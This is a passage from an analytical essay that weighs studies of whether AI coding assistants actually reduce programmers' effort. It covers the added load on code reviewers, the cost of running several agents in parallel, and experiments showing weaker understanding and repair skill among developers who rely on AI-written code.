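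They also estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 0.25. Anything below 1 means that having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose that code and human effort matter equally at some stage, so that 1% more of either would raise its output by about half a percent. If the amount of code grows by a factor of A while human effort stays the same, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

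*(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)*

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The equal weights are only an illustration, and the model assumes, rather than tests, that AI output needs human review. Releases could also lag behind commits because developers run short of ideas worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers write code faster and people check it at about the same speed as before.

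### The load on colleagues

Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent on a task before and after code review, but not the reviewer's time. This matters little if the developer checks the code well enough that the reviewer has no extra work. If the developer leaves some of the checking to the reviewer, some of the developer's saved time comes from giving the reviewer more work.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The changes were also longer, so each reviewer would have had to read roughly three and a half times as many lines to cover everything, which they didn't do.

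| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. Reviewers may have read the code they approved this way, since good code may need no comment, but they probably didn't look at the added code as closely as before. To the extent that they didn't, the company reduced the effort per change by accepting less certainty, which is consistent with the equal-effort claim.

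Other firms seem to have reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools. In the August version of their paper, firms that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

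The two economists revised the paper in November with newer data from 655 firms. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the revision estimates that the time from submission to approval rose by 56%, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The coding and review percentages have different bases, so the net effect depends on how much time a team previously spent on each. A team that spent three hours on review for every ten hours of coding would save 2.3 hours and add 1.3, a net saving of one hour. A team that spent six hours on review for the same amount of coding would add 2.6 hours, a net increase of 0.3 hours. The break-even point is a little over five hours of review for every ten of coding.

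A team can also gain overall while a few of its members do much more work. Chen and Stratton found that 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. If review takes 43% more labour and only two people understand the payment system, those two probably do most of the extra reviewing for it. Hiring more reviewers helps only after they have learned the system.

After reading the revision, Woodruff withdrew his claim that most teams respond to AI by approving changes without reading them. He still suspects that firms like these, which pay for software to analyse their engineering, are more disciplined than most. The company that He and colleagues studied had also set a public target for merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

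### Several agents at once

Agents allow a developer to start a second task while the first is running, as Ptacek does when he gives Codex ten tasks in a morning. This makes time a poor measure even of time saved. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks that would each take her an hour by hand, and finishes all three in 90 minutes. If she records the time from start to finish, each task took 90 minutes, 50% longer than by hand, but if she divides the 90 minutes among the tasks, each took 30, half the time it would take by hand. Some of METR's developers said it was hard to report their time for this reason, and METR considers the times unreliable for people who work this way.

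Dividing the time equally among the tasks gives the more sensible figure for speed, but it probably understates the load. While the agents run, the developer has to remember what she asked of each and what each might get wrong, then return to a problem she left half an hour ago. Three easy tasks may add up to a demanding hour and a half. None of these productivity studies measured load while developers ran several agents at once.

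People who run many agents may also submit less of their work to human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, and it was below 30% for "fleet operators", people who run many agents.

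Agents can't be the whole reason, because only about half of the same group's pull requests received a human review in early 2024, before such tools were in use. The eight-point gap also disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few very productive people probably account for it.

### What reviewers report

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely recalls engineering directors saying in January 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from coding to review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, concluded from its own survey that manual review had become the bottleneck (*Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review*, 2026).

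Much of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell related products. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers and reported a "verification bottleneck". Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a later LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. While 38% said reviews had become slower, 25% said they had become faster.

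The respondents' answers about understanding are probably less affected by the sponsor's interests. Although 82% said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Manual review therefore often falls well short of the full understanding that Grinberg demands, and it still takes a good deal of time. Kerner also cites a survey by the software outsourcing company BairesDev, in which 67% of developers spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year earlier. Some of that increase must come from the growing amount of AI-written code.

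These figures describe delays, workload and confidence, but not tiredness, so the link between a longer review queue and a more exhausted reviewer is an inference. Scientific American offers slightly closer evidence, reporting that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed engineers sometimes helping colleagues with incomplete programs those colleagues had vibe-coded. Some open-source projects have also reported more low-quality AI-written submissions, which take up their main developers' time. The person who submits such a change may have spent five minutes on it and be right that AI saved them a lot of effort.

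### When time saved means effort saved

A large time saving on a fixed task is good evidence that total effort fell too. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers using AI took 44% as long as those without it, so their load per minute would have to be about 2.3 times as high to cancel the saving. That is hard to imagine for a small program with the tests provided.

Smaller savings are much easier to cancel. A developer who takes 18% less time, like the returning developers in METR's second experiment, saves no effort if her load per minute is 22% higher. The SAP developers rated tasks done with AI about one point more demanding on a seven-point scale. A rise from 4 to 5 is an increase of 25%, which gives

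*0.82 × 1.25 = 1.03*

or slightly more effort in total than without AI. The calculation combines two different groups of developers, treats a rating as an exact quantity and relies on an uncertain saving of time, so it can't settle whether effort rose or fell. It does show that the best available figures for professionals are compatible with the equal-effort claim even though they include a saving of time. The same arithmetic allows METR's first group to have saved effort while taking longer.

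The comparison also has to cover the same work. AI assistance saves no time on a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built, and a developer who makes twice as many changes in the same working day has not had an easier day. Counts of pull requests and commits are therefore the weakest evidence about effort.

Finally, the comparison has to include everyone who works on the change. Suppose the programmer with the CSV file saves 20 minutes by sending the assistant's joining function to a colleague without reading it. The colleague has never seen the file or the prompt, and his review takes 30 minutes longer than it would if she could explain the code. She has saved effort and would say so in a survey, but together they have spent ten more minutes than they would have without the assistant.

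## Effects on understanding and later maintenance

Most studies of speed end when the code is finished or merged, but programs often need changes for years afterwards. Suppose the firm with the broken CSV file later adds a column for discounts, so that a correct row now has six cells. The joining function treats every six-cell row as broken, so it adds the date to the end of every address. A programmer who wrote the function herself may anticipate this, but one who only looked at the forty repaired rows may not learn of the problem until a customer reports it.

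### Why some effort is worth spending

In cognitive load theory, germane load goes into building schemas, patterns in long-term memory that people can recall as a unit. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) connects this with the psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties. One of these is the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they have to retrieve it or put it in their own words than if they only read it. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did better at the time but remembered less of what they had handed over.

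Sankaranarayanan also borrows a distinction between offloading and outsourcing from the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner. A pandas expert who asks an assistant for the name of a setting is offloading, because she already understands the problem. A newcomer who asks it to repair the rows is outsourcing, because she also hands over the thinking that would have taught her something. The two requests can look identical, and newcomers often can't tell which parts of the work are syntax and which are the problem itself.

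### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. They first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half had a chat assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

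The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The widely quoted "17% lower" is the gap in percentage points. The AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15% of the total, so the exact size is a little uncertain.

AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. The time limit may have reduced the measured gap, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. AI users found the tasks easier than the others did, but found the quiz about as hard and felt they had learned less.

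Both groups had the same instructions and could search the web, so the experiment compares search plus AI with search alone. That makes it more relevant to the equal-effort claim than a comparison with unaided programming would be. However, the instructions explained the necessary parts of Trio and included examples, so participants may not have needed to search much.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of each group had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could and had no need for Trio afterwards. One later wrote, "I feel like I got lazy". Someone who expected to use Trio for years might have read more carefully.

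Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix more errors. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors taught them how Trio works. For example, Python warns programmers who forget `await`, the keyword that makes the program wait for an operation to finish, and fixing the mistake means learning when Trio needs it. The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but the result is worrying if people are expected to catch an AI's mistakes.

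### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
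| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People in the first three patterns averaged 33% on the quiz. Those in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 without AI. The people who learned about as much as the group without AI therefore saved very little time, as the equal-effort claim predicts if "equally sure" includes understanding the code.

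This is suggestive at best, since the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. More curious or more capable programmers may ask more questions and do better on quizzes. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. The people who relied on AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, so extra time did not guarantee learning.

*Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) describes a similar group of university students, labelled "smart" high users, who rarely asked for code but often asked for explanations and debugging help. Debugging with AI may therefore help or harm learning, depending on whether the student understands the diagnosis or just pastes in the fix. These students also trusted AI-written code the most, so students who trust the code may still think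 about it.

The Trio experiment doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", though many readers thought it did. The developer Sean Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The AI users were slightly faster, if anything, and a quiz taken minutes after a short session can't show what happens to a programmer's skills over years.

### Repairing one's own program

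Sankaranarayanan tested whether 78 students and recent graduates of short, intensive coding courses could repair a program they had just built. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, using React, a JavaScript library that none of them had used professionally.

One group of 26 worked without AI, and another used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in the editor Cursor. The third group used the same assistant with an "explanation gate", which required them to explain in their own words how a block of AI-written code worked before they could add it. A second model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, the model blocked the code and asked guiding questions.

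Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and damaged the function that enrolls a student in a course. The function no longer waited for the server to confirm the enrollment or undid the change if the server refused, so a newly added course would appear on the screen and vanish when the page was reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate |
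|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent building | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| People who fixed the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Among unrestricted AI users, 77% failed the repair, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. The group that explained the code also finished building 23 minutes sooner than the group without AI, wrote better programs and repaired them almost as often. This is evidence against the equal-effort claim, because these beginners seem to have gained a similar understanding in less time.

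The comparison with search is weak, though, because the group without AI couldn't search for examples and adapt them. They could read only React's official documentation, and a warning appeared if they pasted in more than 20 characters. They had also met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so many probably had less code to check for the fault, which may have made their repair easier.

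The gate may also have prepared its users for this particular fault, because it always asked how the code updated the application's state (the data it currently holds), and the damaged function handled those updates badly. Of the participants in this group who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The benefit might have been smaller for a fault elsewhere in the program.

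The numbers allow a rough estimate of when understanding is worth its cost. The gate added about 16 minutes of building time and raised the share of successful repairs by 38 percentage points. Suppose a failed repair costs two hours because someone has to study the program from scratch. The gate then saves an average of

*0.38 × 120 = 46 minutes*

whenever such a repair is needed. It pays for itself if the chance of needing one is above about 35%. For a script that will run once, the explanations would waste time. For a program that a firm will use for years, they would probably save it, as long as the programmer has to make the repair without AI.

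### Whether searching leaves the same gaps

Defenders of AI can reply that people who copy code from the web don't understand it either. One of Brandt's students had copied the same database code hundreds of times without learning it. To test this reply, an experiment has to compare what AI users and web users know afterwards.

Bergh and Vassar retested their students at the University of New South Wales, where the ChatGPT users had written better programs but scored lower on the immediate quiz. After 48 hours, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the Google group 52%, almost the same gap as before. The ChatGPT users therefore seem to have learned less to begin with, or at least less that the quiz could detect, rather than forgotten more quickly. They also attributed 45% of their submitted code to themselves, compared with 81% in the Google group.

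The Google users' extra time on the problems may not fully explain the gap, since Kumar and colleagues gave students equal time with each tool and still found lower quiz scores with ChatGPT on the harder of two ideas. Outside programming, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who tended to gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the researchers report that the difference remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when everyone used Google but only some saw its AI summaries. They think people learn more when they gather and combine the information themselves.

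*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* reports an experiment at the Technical University of Munich that gives the reply more support. Students used an AI tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT or only traditional web resources. Both AI groups did better on the programming exercises and reported lower load and less frustration than the web group, but they didn't gain more conceptual knowledge or understand code better. If they learned about as much with less strain, most of the effort they avoided may have been extraneous load.

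AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test they took without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. Programmers could use the time an assistant saves the same way, but Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted users mostly didn't.

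Searchers have gaps in their understanding, but in these programming experiments they understood the material at least as well as AI users. Search probably has this advantage because programmers have to compare examples and adapt one, which they don't need to do when an assistant returns code that already fits.

### Cognitive debt

These experiments each followed individuals through a short task. Storey (2026), a computer scientist, writes about teams that work on the same software for months. She uses the term cognitive debt for the understanding that a team loses as it produces code quickly. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later, whereas cognitive debt "lives in the brains of the developers" (Storey, quoted in Willison, 2026). A team can have tidy code that passes all its tests and still not know what the program is supposed to do, how the code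 does it or how to change it safely.

Suppose a colleague of the programmer with the CSV file has an agent write a monthly report that counts orders by town, taking the last word of each address as the town. When dates start appearing at the end of the addresses, the report fails. The colleague has never heard of the joining function that the report depends on. Each piece of code may be easy to read, but nobody knows how the pieces fit together.

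Storey says she saw this happen while teaching an entrepreneurship course. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) quotes the start of her story, in which student teams hurried to release features and meet deadlines. Storey's later article, *Cognitive debt*, reports that practitioners who responded to her posts confirmed that it was a significant problem for them. People who recognise a problem are more likely to write in about it, so these responses don't show how common it is. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026) describes two interns who used AI equally often but differed in whether they engaged with what it produced, and warns that engineers' satisfaction scores can hide the problem.

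Some interview evidence suggests that AI tools make work smoother at first but harder once developers have to debug code they didn't write, which adds to their fatigue (Starr and Storey, cited in Burelli and colleagues). A satisfaction survey taken in the first month could easily miss this later difficulty. Code from a forum can cause the same problem, although a programmer usually copies less of it at a time.

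*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* links incomplete checking to a loss of ownership and understanding, but also finds that shared conventions can limit the loss. If everything in a team's program follows the same conventions, a developer can understand much of a new piece of code without having written it or studied every line. The loss of understanding may therefore grow more slowly than the amount of unread code. Conventions help the developer find the function that cleans up addresses, but she can't tell from them that it treats every six-cell row as broken.

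### Whether AI can do the later work

Another reply is that programmers will have AI when they maintain the code, so understanding it matters less. Participants could not use AI for the quiz in the Trio experiment or the repair in the React experiment, and working without it is now unusual. A current coding agent would probably find the missing `await` within minutes, because the symptom is easy to describe and reproduce.

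*Echoes of AI* also gives some support to this reply, since it found that the earlier use of AI made no clear difference to the developers who later changed the code. A programmer who never understood her own AI-written code is in much the same position as someone new to the project. She has lost the advantage of having written it, but newcomers routinely learn to maintain other people's programs.

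The reply is weaker when the AI can't find the fault. The developer whose matrix code was right only by coincidence had to rewrite it by hand. In the Trio experiment, the four people who relied on AI for debugging took the longest. Both cases involve few people. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, so better models will presumably make such failures rarer.

Agents may not help as much when nobody notices the fault or knows what the program should do. An agent can fix the function quickly once someone sees that addresses end in dates, but someone also has to decide whether the old orders need correcting. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive debt revisited*, asks how teams can record their intentions and keep a shared understanding of their software. A note saying that the function expects five cells, or a test that fails when the number changes, would help both the programmer and her agent.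 Stannard's specifications and examples serve the same purpose for ShellSyntaxTree.

None of these experiments let people use AI during the repair, so they can't show how much a programmer's own understanding still helps when an agent is available. There is also little evidence about long-term skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently, in a way that fits AI-assisted practice, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

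### Ways to restore understanding

Retyping AI-written code seems to be a poor way to understand it better. In the Trio experiment, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference between the two groups' quiz scores, and the people who retyped the code took about as long as those without AI. The Aalborg students who had to type out Copilot's suggestions found it frustrating.

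There is better evidence for having users explain the code themselves. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass Sankaranarayanan's gate and spent a median of about 14 minutes on it in total. At first, 72% called it annoying or an obstacle. Most rejected explanations just restated the prompt or the variable names, and one participant who kept doing this failed the repair. Among the unrestricted users, who had no gate, the six who fixed the fault had asked an average of 4.2 explanatory questions while building, compared with 0.4 for those who failed.

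Reading an explanation may improve understanding less than producing one. White and colleagues let students ask Gemini to explain code, and their quiz scores were no higher than when they read without it. The generation effect predicts that producing an explanation helps more, but the two experiments used different tasks and nobody compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

A programmer can also ask the assistant only about concepts and write the code herself. The seven people who did this in the Trio experiment scored about as well as the control group and finished a few minutes sooner. They made many errors but fixed them without help. In effect, they used the assistant as faster documentation and did the adapting themselves, which is closer to search-and-adapt than to having AI write the code.

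An assistant designed to teach doesn't necessarily improve learning. In the Munich experiment, the AI tutor increased students' motivation and unrestricted ChatGPT did not, but TUM reports no gain in conceptual understanding from either. Anthropic recommends the learning modes in products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code but presents no tests of them.

The remedies suggested for teams are based on opinion. Willison quotes a developer named Mario, who advises programmers to generate only as much code each day as they can review, and to write by hand the parts that define the system, such as its architecture. Willison agrees that programmers need more discipline but doubts that writing by hand is the best way to achieve it. He also proposes interactive explanations for code that programmers have lost track of. Storey was still asking readers for practices that work in real teams.

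These remedies may also suit beginners better than experts. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the gate might be purely extraneous load for experienced developers, and suggests that a future version require less explanation as users gain expertise. A developer with ten years of React experience gains little from explaining routine React code, though she may still need to explain an assumption about her firm's data.
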